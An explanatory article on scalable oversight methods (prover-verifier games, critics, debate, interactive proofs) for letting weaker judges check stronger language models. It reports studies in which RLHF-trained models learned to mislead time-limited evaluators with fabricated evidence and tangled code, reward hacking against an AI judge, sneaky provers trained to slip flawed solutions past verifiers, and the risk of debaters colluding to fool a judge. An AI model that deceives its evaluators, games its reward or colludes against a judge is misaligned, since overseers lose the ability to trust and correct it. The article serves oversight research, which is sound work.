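# Prover-verifier games and debate: how a challenger can help a weaker judge check a language model's answers

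## What problem do these protocols try to solve?

Prover-verifier games, trained critics and AI safety via debate are methods for checking a language model's answers when the checker is weaker than the model. Each uses an adversary. In a debate, a rival model argues against the answer before a judge. A critic tries to find errors in the answer and reports them. In a prover-verifier game, a "sneaky" prover is rewarded for writing wrong solutions that the checker accepts, and the checker learns from them what to reject. The methods belong to a field called scalable oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's problem as how to supply accurate training supervision for increasingly powerful models. The basic idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince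 a weak verifier that a claim is true.

### A proof that looked right

In February 2026, OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the ten problems of First Proof, a set of research questions whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. OpenAI at first believed that the model's proof for the second problem was likely correct. After the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists the attempt as incorrect.

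A reader who could not have found a proof has to judge it mostly by surface signs, such as whether the steps seem to follow, the notation is in order and the references look real. AI-written proofs do well on these signs. For a second round of First Proof in June 2026, about thirty expert referees graded solutions from four AI systems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a recurring complaint that the solutions worked through routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain the result. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that grading such a solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

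Experts can also read only a limited amount of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts at once. A day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error that broke a central argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Other models can do some of the reading, but they miss errors too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Leading models checked the draft in twelve independent rounds and found nothing wrong. A system built to find errors then found one, which affected three places in the draft. The problem is worse when the judge is weak. An experiment in *FormalJudge* (2026) paired models of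 four sizes from one family, with one model as the judge and the other as the agent suspected of deceiving it. Judges were less accurate when the agents were larger, and the smaller judges were the least accurate.

### Approval as a reward

Accepting one bad proof is a bounded mistake. The trouble grows when the reader's approval becomes the signal from which a model learns.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, each answer receives a numerical score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The common variants differ in where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a sample of answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. The predictions serve as the reward because having people rate every answer would be too expensive.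 In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges the answers and scores them. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests on code.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) seems the obvious choice where an answer key exists, because a program checks the answers and can't be persuaded. But the key usually covers only part of the task. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, that a coding agent should write maintainable code as well as code that passes its tests. It also shouldn't pass the tests by tampering with them. A person or a model has to judge whatever the key doesn't cover, and convincing a judge is often easier than doing the task. A model can then learn to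 exploit systematic errors in its reward signal, which is called reward hacking.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: the correctness developers want, the verdict of a human evaluator with limited time, and the proxy for that verdict used in training. Training pushes up the proxy. If the proxy reflects people's weaknesses, an answer that wrongly scores well on it may also fool people. To test this, the researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups tested on these tasks, but evaluators approved more answers after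 training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from judgements on this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward learned from general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

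When readers accept more of a model's wrong answers, its approval rate rises, and a developer who tracks only that rate would mistake the change for progress. Suppose a model is right half the time and readers accept 90% of its correct answers. If they also accept 41% of its wrong answers, they approve about 66% of all answers, and about 69% of the approved answers are correct. If they accept 65% of the wrong answers instead, they approve about 78% of all answers, but only about 58% of the approved answers are correct.

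The programmers among the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's output than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so the evaluators had not become lazier. After training, the reading model fabricated more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests its evaluators tried. The models were small by current standards, and three minutes is a short time to check a passage of about 5,000 tokens, so the exact figures should not carry over to patient experts. In a more telling control run, Wen and colleagues trained the model on true correctness. It misled people far less often, which points to the flawed proxy as the cause.

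An accurate reward does not make a model's solutions readable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that evaluators with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging grade-school mathematics solutions from a model optimised purely for right answers as when judging those from less optimised models.

An AI judge fails in a similar way. In the paper behind the DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its only source of reward. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. They could see the fall only because they had an answer key that they kept out of training. Developers need these protocols for tasks that have no answer key, but researchers usually test them this way, on tasks that have one, because otherwise they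 could not tell a good verdict from a bad one.

### When is checking easier than producing?

All the protocols assume that checking an answer takes less ability, or less work, than producing it. Factorisation is a clear example. RSA-260, a number from an old cryptographic challenge, has 260 digits and is the product of two secret primes. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, published one of the two factors. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that, by Lu's own account, the search took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth roughly $414,000. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that checking the factor takes one division. If there is no remainder, the answer is right, whether or not Lu is honest and however he found it.

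Formal proof can create the same kind of gap. Liu notes that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced in November 2026 is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose proofs a small program can check mechanically. Nobody needs to read those lines to know that the steps hold. But somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians take it to mean, and few questions outside mathematics and software have a formal statement.

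Guan and colleagues give an example of a short answer that takes a long time to check. A model is given hundreds of pages of a company's records and outputs a yes or no for each law to indicate whether the company broke it. An expert confirming even one of these answers the obvious way would have to read the records too, and do so again for every training example. Here the assumption holds only if someone can direct the expert to the pages that matter.

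Checking a research plan may be no easier than writing one. Suppose a model proposes a three-year programme on some disease. A reader can check whether the papers it cites exist and whether the sample sizes are adequate, but deciding whether the central idea is worth pursuing takes much the same judgement as writing a good plan. The outcome that would settle the question is years away. Brown-Cohen and Kenton count open-ended research among the tasks that are entirely fuzzy. Even in mathematics, where proofs have a definite standard, Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI systems produce interesting conjectures or useful frameworks.

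The protocols also rely on a narrower form of the assumption, that errors are easier to confirm than to find. Liu gives this as a reason for the design of the error-hunting system that caught the flaw in the Manin draft, and cites evidence that language models that fail to locate a mistake in a chain of reasoning can often correct it once told where it is. An adversary can therefore help by finding errors, so that the judge only has to confirm them. This helps less with the research plan, because an opponent can raise a plausible objection to any plan, and a judge who cannot assess the plan may also be unable to tell a fatal objection from a routine one.

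### One wrong answer, four arrangements

One wrong solution from OpenAI's 2024 experiment is short enough to follow in full. Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. How old is the father? Shawna is 9, so he is 45. A sneaky prover restated the conditions correctly, then calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 15 × 5 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but the first step multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3. A judge who found this puzzle as hard as readers found a First Proof problem could miss that mistake.

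A **judge alone** sees the question and the solution that ends in 75. The layout is tidy and the arithmetic is correct. The line with the 5 looks no more suspect than any other, so the judge has to compare every step with the question, which it probably couldn't manage for a forty-page proof.

**Consultancy** adds a conversation. A single model argues for 75 and answers the judge's questions, with nobody opposing it. If the judge asks where the 5 comes from, the model can reply that the question says "five times as old", though that phrase describes a different pair of people. A sharp judge may still find the error, but must think of the right question without help. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that chatbot users are ordinarily in this situation. Consultancy is also the usual baseline for debate. The judge gets a capable model's arguments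 in both, so comparing them shows what the opponent contributes beyond the extra conversation.

A critic can give the judge a short note alongside the question and solution. For example, the note might point out that the second step multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three. The judge can then check that one number against the question. But a critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution has an incentive to write an equally confident note against the correct answer, 45, so a note doesn't prove there is an error. In some versions, the model that wrote the solution can reply before the judge decides.

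In a **two-sided debate**, one model defends 75, the other defends 45, and each attacks the other's case. The judge sees both answers, the arguments for them and the replies. The disagreement soon narrows to whether Shawna is three or five times as old as Aliya, which one sentence of the question settles. The hope is that a lie is easier to refute than to defend, so that the model defending 75 runs out of replies first. The distinction between this arrangement and the previous one is loose. Kenton and colleagues call their game a debate because both players compete for the same judge's verdict, even though the second player only attacks and has no answer of its own.

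### Two meanings of "verifier"

In a prover-verifier game, the verifier is the weak party that judges the answers. OpenAI's verifier was a small model that scored solutions and had roughly a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Elsewhere, "verifier" refers to the party that challenges answers. Liu describes an error-hunting system called OSVerify as a "verification agent". One part of it proposes possible errors and another decides whether each is real, so it contains both a critic and something close to a judge. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a "verifier" model challenges the prover and also decides when to accept the answer.

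A stronger verifier is better if "verifier" means the party that looks for errors. In a prover-verifier game, though, the verifier is weak on purpose, because a prover that has to satisfy a weak reader learns to write solutions a weak reader can follow. It is clearer to call the party that looks for errors a "critic" and keep "verifier" for the weak party that accepts or rejects answers. To be reliable, the verifier needs both completeness (correct answers can win acceptance) and soundness (wrong ones cannot).

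### Better verdicts or better models

At test time, someone already has an answer and wants to know whether to rely on it. The critic or opponent has to run on every question, and the measure of success is how often the judge is right. Zhang and colleagues study this use with a person reviewing a fixed model's answer.

In training, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, and the aim is to raise the model's accuracy and keep it up as training continues. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the first player's opening answer when they deploy the model and discard the rest of the debate. They do not require the opponent to be truthful, so long as its pressure leaves the first player's answers correct, and they compare it to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts.

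A judge can be good enough to evaluate a model at test time but not to train it. Suppose a judge errs on one answer in a hundred, always on answers of the same recognisable kind. It would be an excellent judge at test time, but training against it would reward the model for producing more answers of that kind, until most of its answers were like that. Random errors do less harm in training because they add noise without giving the model a pattern to exploit.

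Debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that at test time, already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge instead. They would therefore first train the models through debate, starting before the models are inclined to collude, and only then run occasional full debates at test time to catch bad behaviour.

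## How can a weak verifier check a stronger prover it does not trust?

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She doesn't trust the friend, but she can test the claim. She shows the friend one ball in each hand, puts both behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out again. The friend then has to say whether she swapped them.

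If the colours differ, the friend gets this right every time. If the balls are the same colour, nothing the friend sees depends on the coin, so any answer is right with probability 1/2. A cheat therefore passes one round with probability 1/2 and ten rounds with probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. The woman doesn't need to see colours, but she does need a coin flip that the friend can't see or predict.

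This is an interactive proof, an idea Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. László Babai published a related version that year, in which the prover can see the verifier's coin tosses. The ball test fails under Babai's rule because the friend could tell the answer from the coin. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved a year later that any problem with a secret-coin proof also has a public-coin proof, which uses a different protocol.

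### Completeness and soundness

The friend is the prover and the woman is the verifier. In the general definition, the verifier may toss coins but must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The prover may compute for as long as it likes. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, state the two requirements with separate error rates, here called e and s:

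- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, for every true claim, the verifier accepts after its exchange with P with probability at least 1 − e.
- Soundness: for every prover and every false claim, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

The two error rates must add up to less than 1, because otherwise a verifier that accepted or rejected by coin toss would meet the definition. In the ball test, e is 0 and s is (1/2)^k after k rounds.

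A verifier needs both soundness and completeness, because it could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. Completeness needs only one capable, honest prover, but soundness has to hold against all provers, including one that has the verifier's code. Because of soundness, the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover.

A weaker form of soundness covers only provers that run in polynomial time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) calls it computational soundness, as opposed to the statistical soundness defined above. It may suit language models because their computing power is limited, but the guarantee weakens as developers give them more computing time, since a cheating prover's chance of success depends on how long it can compute.

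### One message or several

The factor of RSA-260 that Lu published is a proof in a single message. NP is the class of problems for which every true claim has a short, easily checked proof of this kind.

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for which nobody knows how to write such a message in general. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling, but to show that they are not, it would have to rule out every relabelling. If the verifier can ask questions, the ball trick works again. The verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and asks which graph it started from. A powerful enough prover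 can always answer correctly when the graphs are not isomorphic, but it can only guess when they are.

With enough rounds, interactive proofs let a verifier check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class of problems, called PSPACE, also appears in the theory of debate.

Completeness guarantees only that some prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and the prover at hand may not be able to. Shu and colleagues tested language models on tasks where they had to convince a fixed verifier of a claim that was always true. The verifiers would have accepted a false claim with probability at most 2^−23, about one in 8.4 million. Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 25 of the 36 single-message tasks and 21 of the 40 multi-round ones. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, passed about 20 and 9, respectively. Many failures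 had little to do with the mathematics. In about 44% of its failed multi-round attempts, Sol mishandled the protocol or its tools. When the researchers told Terra how each problem had been constructed and suggested a strategy, its passes on the multi-round tasks rose from 9 to 22. These failures don't weaken soundness, but they mean that a user of such a system would have rejected many true claims.

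### Verifiers written by hand

The small program that checks Lean proofs is a verifier whose soundness doesn't depend on learning. Unless the program has a bug or Lean's rules are inconsistent, no prover, however persuasive, can make it accept a false theorem.

As with the Riemann proof, somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement is the right one. Lean would confirm both 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 and 3 × 3 × 5 = 45, since both are true. The sneaky prover made its mistake about Shawna's age when it turned an English sentence into a formula, which happens before Lean checks anything. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit in their own method, where checking a formal object doesn't show that it represents what somebody claimed in words. A formal check also can't catch false facts, since a proof that starts from a false record can still be valid.

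*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) generalises this arrangement. A programmer writes a verifier for one task and proves that its soundness error is at most some small s. A model then outputs an answer and replies to the verifier's questions about it, and the verifier accepts or rejects. A model is "self-proving" to degree β if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β when inputs are drawn from a given distribution.

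The bound s holds for every input and every prover, whereas β is only an average. Suppose β is 0.9 and s is 0.001. At most 0.1% of the outputs can be both wrong and accepted, so at least 89.9% of the outputs are right. A 90% benchmark score indicates similar average accuracy but gives users no way to tell whether a particular answer is wrong. Here they can run the verifier, which rejects a wrong answer with probability at least 99.9%. The average still matters for interpreting an acceptance. At β = 0.9, at most about 0.11% of accepted answers are wrong, but if a model were nearly always wrong, most of its few accepted answers might be wrong too.

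Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of exchanges that the verifier accepted. Someone has to supply these records, and they can be easier to produce by working backwards. For example, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is hard, but a trainer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model interacts with the verifier directly and learns only from the exchanges that the verifier accepts. If the verifier never accepts, the model learns nothing, so it makes sense to start with transcript learning. Amit and colleagues count RLVR, the answer-key training described earlier, as an implementation of this second method.

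These methods only work for tasks where someone can write a verifier and prove it sound. Hammond and Adam-Day's motivating example is code that must meet a specification partly written in ordinary language and partly left to common knowledge. Nobody can write a complete checker for that, so the verifier has to learn how to check it.

### Why the order of play matters

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a prover and a verifier, both neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. They therefore cooperate when the correct answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". The prover sends one message, and the verifier asks no questions.

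Whether this produces a sound verifier depends on who chooses a strategy first. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) then chooses a reply. Their strategies form a Stackelberg equilibrium when the follower's is a best reply and the leader could not do better by committing to a different strategy, given how the follower would respond. In a Nash equilibrium, which suits players who choose at the same time, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

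A small game adapted from Anil and colleagues' proof shows the difference. A claim is true or false with equal probability. The prover knows which, but the verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover can either send a proof when the claim is true and admit it when the claim is false, or send a blank every time. It cannot fake a proof. The verifier can either accept only when it receives a proof, or ignore the message and accept half the time. Each player tries to minimize a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to that player's goal: the correct answer for the verifier, acceptance for the prover. Some penalties are infinite in the original game, so the table keeps them finite by assuming that the verifier is never more than 99% sure.

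| Prover's strategy | Verifier accepts only a proof | Verifier ignores the message |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a proof when there is one | Prover 3.33, verifier 0.01 | Prover 1, verifier 1 |
| Always sends a blank | Prover 6.64, verifier 3.33 | Prover 1, verifier 1 |

If the prover goes first and commits to sending proofs, the verifier's best reply is to accept only proofs. The prover's loss is then 3.33, almost all of it from false claims that the verifier confidently rejects. If the prover instead commits to sending blanks, the verifier would lose 3.33 by still insisting on proof, so it does better to guess, and the prover's loss is only 1. The prover therefore sends blanks, and the verifier learns to ignore the prover. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

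If the verifier goes first, it can commit to accepting only proofs, which means rejecting blanks even when the claim is true. The prover's loss is then 6.64 if it sends a blank and 3.33 if it uses a proof strategy, so it sends proofs, and the verifier's loss is 0.01. Without this commitment, the verifier's best response to a blank would be to guess.

When the prover and verifier choose at the same time, the top-left and bottom-right cells are both Nash equilibria. The players may settle on the useful one, or they may get stuck in the other, with a silent prover and a verifier that ignores it, because neither gains by changing alone.

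The outcome also depends on when the players learn which claim is at issue. For a neural network, choosing a strategy means setting its weights. A verifier that set its weights after seeing the claim could store the right answer in them instead of learning a checking rule. Anil and colleagues compare eight orders of play. In the two where the verifier commits first and the claim comes later, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when it is complete and sound. When the players move together and the claim comes later, every complete and sound pair is an equilibrium, but so are some useless pairs. In the other five orders, whether a pair is an equilibrium doesn't show whether it is complete and sound. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar verifier-first result for the game behind OpenAI's experiment.

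### Toy experiments

Computing a verifier-first equilibrium for neural networks takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained with alternating updates, aiming for a Nash equilibrium instead. They then tested whether the result would still hold if the verifier had moved first. To do this, they froze the verifier, trained the prover further against it, and then optimised the messages directly. High accuracy during training would not have been enough evidence, because a verifier can score well by relying on a "tell", an accidental feature of the prover's messages that correlates with true claims.

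One experiment was a version of the game above with 16 possible messages. The other used 10-by-10-pixel images, each containing a red or blue plus sign. The prover argued that the plus was blue, and the verifier could examine only part of the image, so it needed advice on where to look. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus. When there wasn't one, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it.

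In both experiments, the frozen verifiers still accepted true claims under attack. They also scored 1.0 for rejecting false ones, except when the researchers optimised the messages on the image task, where the score was 0.99. Verifiers trained with a fully cooperative prover scored zero on this measure, so the adversarial training evidently mattered. The paper calls the measure both precision and specificity, but a score of zero makes sense as specificity, the share of false claims rejected. The image results come from the best of four training runs, at the checkpoint that held up best under attack, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. These results show that training can find a robust checking rule on a toy problem, but not that it does so reliably.

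### A learned verifier that asks questions

Anil and colleagues' theorem covers provers that always send the same message for the same input. Hammond and Adam-Day show that without this restriction and a related one on the verifier, a verifier-first equilibrium no longer guarantees a valid proof system, and a valid proof system need not be an equilibrium. In their game, a neural interactive proof, the two sides exchange messages over many rounds, and the losses depend on the worst case instead of the average. If a verifier always misjudges one program in a thousand and no others, its average error is 0.1% but its worst-case error is 100%, and a prover that submits that program always wins.

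Under worst-case losses, a pair of strategies is again a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate verifier-first equilibrium, provided the problem has a valid proof system at all. Training for this is hard because a finite sample of inputs may not contain the worst one. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding a third player that searches for inputs on which the verifier fails. This assumes that the third player can reach every possible input.

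They tested several protocols on two tasks. In the first, small networks had to decide whether two graphs of about ten points were isomorphic. With many rounds, verifiers learned to classify the valid cases almost perfectly. The one-message game brought no improvement because a good strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask for its counterpart in the other, which requires the verifier to send messages. Compared with an exchange with a prover that sent random messages, the benefit was largest for verifiers too small to solve the task alone.

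In the second task, which was closer to real use, GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which judged whether a Python program met its specification. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Training with either the many-round protocol or a variant with two provers that could not communicate with each other improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain may reflect a poorly trained baseline. Sometimes replacing the verifier's guess with the true label during training made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, but had little effect on the interactive protocols' average accuracy.

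### When the verifier is a person

A person checking a chatbot's answer is also a weak verifier, but one who makes mistakes when checking. Zhang and colleagues work out which guarantees still hold despite these mistakes. In their example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check fails with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says.

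Let q be the highest probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim (here 1 − 1/J), and let r be a lower bound on the probability that the person executes the check correctly. If every botched check counts as a pass, a false claim passes a round with probability at most 1 − r(1 − q). The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1 and divides it by this bound after each pass. The organiser rejects the claim after a single failure and accepts it when the score reaches 1/s. For a false claim, the score never rises on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/s is at most s.

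If an honest model gives an adequate reply with probability at least a, and acceptance takes K rounds, then the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least (ar)^K. Adding rounds therefore protects against false claims but also gives true claims more chances to fail.

Zhang and colleagues give checking the product of two matrices as an example of a review that works. Each round is a randomised test that catches a wrong product at least half the time. With assumed values of 0.99 for a and about 0.99 for r, five rounds keep false acceptance below 3.3% and true acceptance above 91%. Multiplying the matrices by hand is exact in principle, but under the same assumptions a person would make enough mistakes to allow 6.2% false acceptance.

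For the schedule, with 100 requirements, an r of 0.9 and a target of 5% false acceptance, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Requiring that many reduces the guaranteed probability of accepting a true claim to almost zero.

Several strict conditions must therefore hold. The claim must have a definite truth value and stay fixed during the review. Every check that counts as evidence must have a known chance of exposing an error. Requests for clarification therefore don't count, though the reviewer can mix them with random checks. The bound r must hold even when a model gives accurate answers in a confusing layout. The reviewer must also have the time and attention to make enough checks. Nobody has yet measured r or a for human reviewers.

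The paper's simulations drop these conditions and let a second language model ask any question. *Trust but Verify* (2026), the source of most of the simulations, warns that a model judging near the limit of its competence can reject good arguments and miss bad ones, which breaks both completeness and soundness. The results fit that warning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without any revision, and only 7 of 47 wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. A stronger pair did better on the same exam, where Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 74% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

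### What a trained network lacks

Ten rounds with the balls reduce a cheating prover's chance of passing to 1/1,024 because the coin tosses are independent. Having a neural network read the same proof ten times doesn't reduce the risk of error nearly as much. If its training causes it to overlook a certain kind of step, it will probably do so each time, much as twelve rounds of model checks missed the error in the Manin draft.

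Soundness also covers every possible prover, while training and testing cover only those that somebody produced. A programmer can prove a bound on s for a hand-written verifier, but nobody can yet derive one from a network's weights. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers might accept wrong proofs that their attacks failed to find. Their theorems also describe play at equilibrium, which real training at best approaches, and they warn that a system deployed before reaching equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Hammond and Adam-Day say that their method should not count as a guarantee of safety. They also worry that this kind of training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill might carry over to misleading people.

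The theorems about learned verifiers also assume that the verifier could learn a complete and sound checking rule. This is reasonable for arithmetic or graphs, but nobody has shown that a weak verifier could follow any rule that separates good plans from bad ones for something like the three-year research plan. If no such rule exists, there is no sound equilibrium for training to find.

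## How are language models trained in a prover-verifier game?

Zhang and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly used prover-verifier games to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes the main test of this idea on language models, a 2024 experiment by OpenAI. The experiment aimed to improve legibility, meaning how easily a reader can tell whether a solution is right. A solution can be legible even if the model found the answer in a different way from the one it wrote down.

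### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems like the one about Shawna's father. They came from a public collection called GSM8K, to which the researchers added about 100,000 problems generated by ChatGPT. Every problem has a known numerical answer, so a program can mark a solution by its final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through a wrong step therefore counts as right. The researchers trained the prover on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half, so the verifier never scored the prover on a problem the verifier had trained on.

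Training took several rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The original prover and the provers from all earlier rounds supply solutions to the verifier's problems, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones from each.
2. A fresh copy of the small model learns from these solutions to score right ones above wrong ones.
3. A fresh copy of the large model learns, by reinforcement learning, to write solutions that this verifier scores highly. A random draw decides whether it plays the helpful or the sneaky role. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
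4. The new prover's solutions join the collection for the next round.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the collection of solutions changes. At first the wrong solutions are ordinary mistakes, but later collections also include solutions written to deceive the verifier. As OpenAI explains, a trick that fooled one verifier becomes training data for the next, so the trick stops working and the sneaky prover has to find another.

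The same model plays both the helpful and sneaky provers, with a different prompt for each role. The sneaky prompt calls for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, with the stated purpose of helping a student understand the problem. It also includes a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

### The verifier's loss and the prover's reward

The verifier gives each solution a score V, which can be any number. It learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, by minimising

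−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)) + λV²

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a difference in scores into a probability, and V² is an average over the sampled solutions. If the verifier gives the right solution 2 and the wrong one 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the first term is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the first term is 1.31. The second term, weighted by a constant λ, keeps the scores centred near zero. Without it, adding 100 to every score on a problem would leave the loss unchanged. The paper prints the first term without its minus sign, but minimising that version would teach the verifier to prefer wrong solutions.

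The prover's reward is called signed relative convincingness. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, either helpful or sneaky. The verifier scores the solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's average from each score. If the difference is positive, the reward is that difference when the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and minus that difference when it doesn't. Any solution that scores at or below the average gets a reward of −1, whether or not it fits the role.

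Suppose the verifier scores four solutions 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their average is 0.5.

| Verifier's score | Score minus average | Helpful, right answer | Helpful, wrong answer | Sneaky, right answer | Sneaky, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets its lowest reward, −1.5, for a wrong solution that the verifier rates as very convincing. But it also gets a lower reward for a right solution rated as unconvincing (−1) than for a wrong one rated as mildly convincing (−0.5). This breaks a condition of the theorem behind the game, which requires any solution that fits the prover's role to get a higher reward than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues used these rewards anyway because they worked better in practice.

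They also tried a reward that meets the condition more closely. It gave the verifier's score to every solution that fitted the prover's role and a flat −2 to every other. The verifier did not become steadily harder to fool, and the researchers think style was the reason. Most right solutions come from the helpful prover and most wrong ones from the sneaky prover, so the verifier can use any difference in style between the two to judge a solution. To measure the difference, they trained a very small model to recognise which role had written a solution. Under the −2 reward, it could tell the roles apart easily throughout training. Under the reward in the table, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did little better than guessing.

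### Right answers that people struggled to check

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for right final answers. Its accuracy rose well above the starting model's. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

Kirchner and colleagues measured legibility by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was right, without scratch paper or a calculator. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each model, so a contractor who approved everything would have scored 50%. The researchers dropped four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. They also left out problems for which a model's sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about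 a third of the problems in each round, so the results cover only problems that the model solved some of the time.

In this study, people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for right answers. They were also slower on those solutions, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the prover often got wrong, where a check is most useful. They had only 45 seconds, so the study can't show whether people with more time would have had the same trouble.

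Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain how a model's writing can get worse while its answers improve. The reward is based on the final answer, not on how the text before it is written. They prove that this kind of training can take a model arbitrarily far from human language without lowering its reward, whereas training it to imitate a fixed set of worked solutions can take it only a limited distance.

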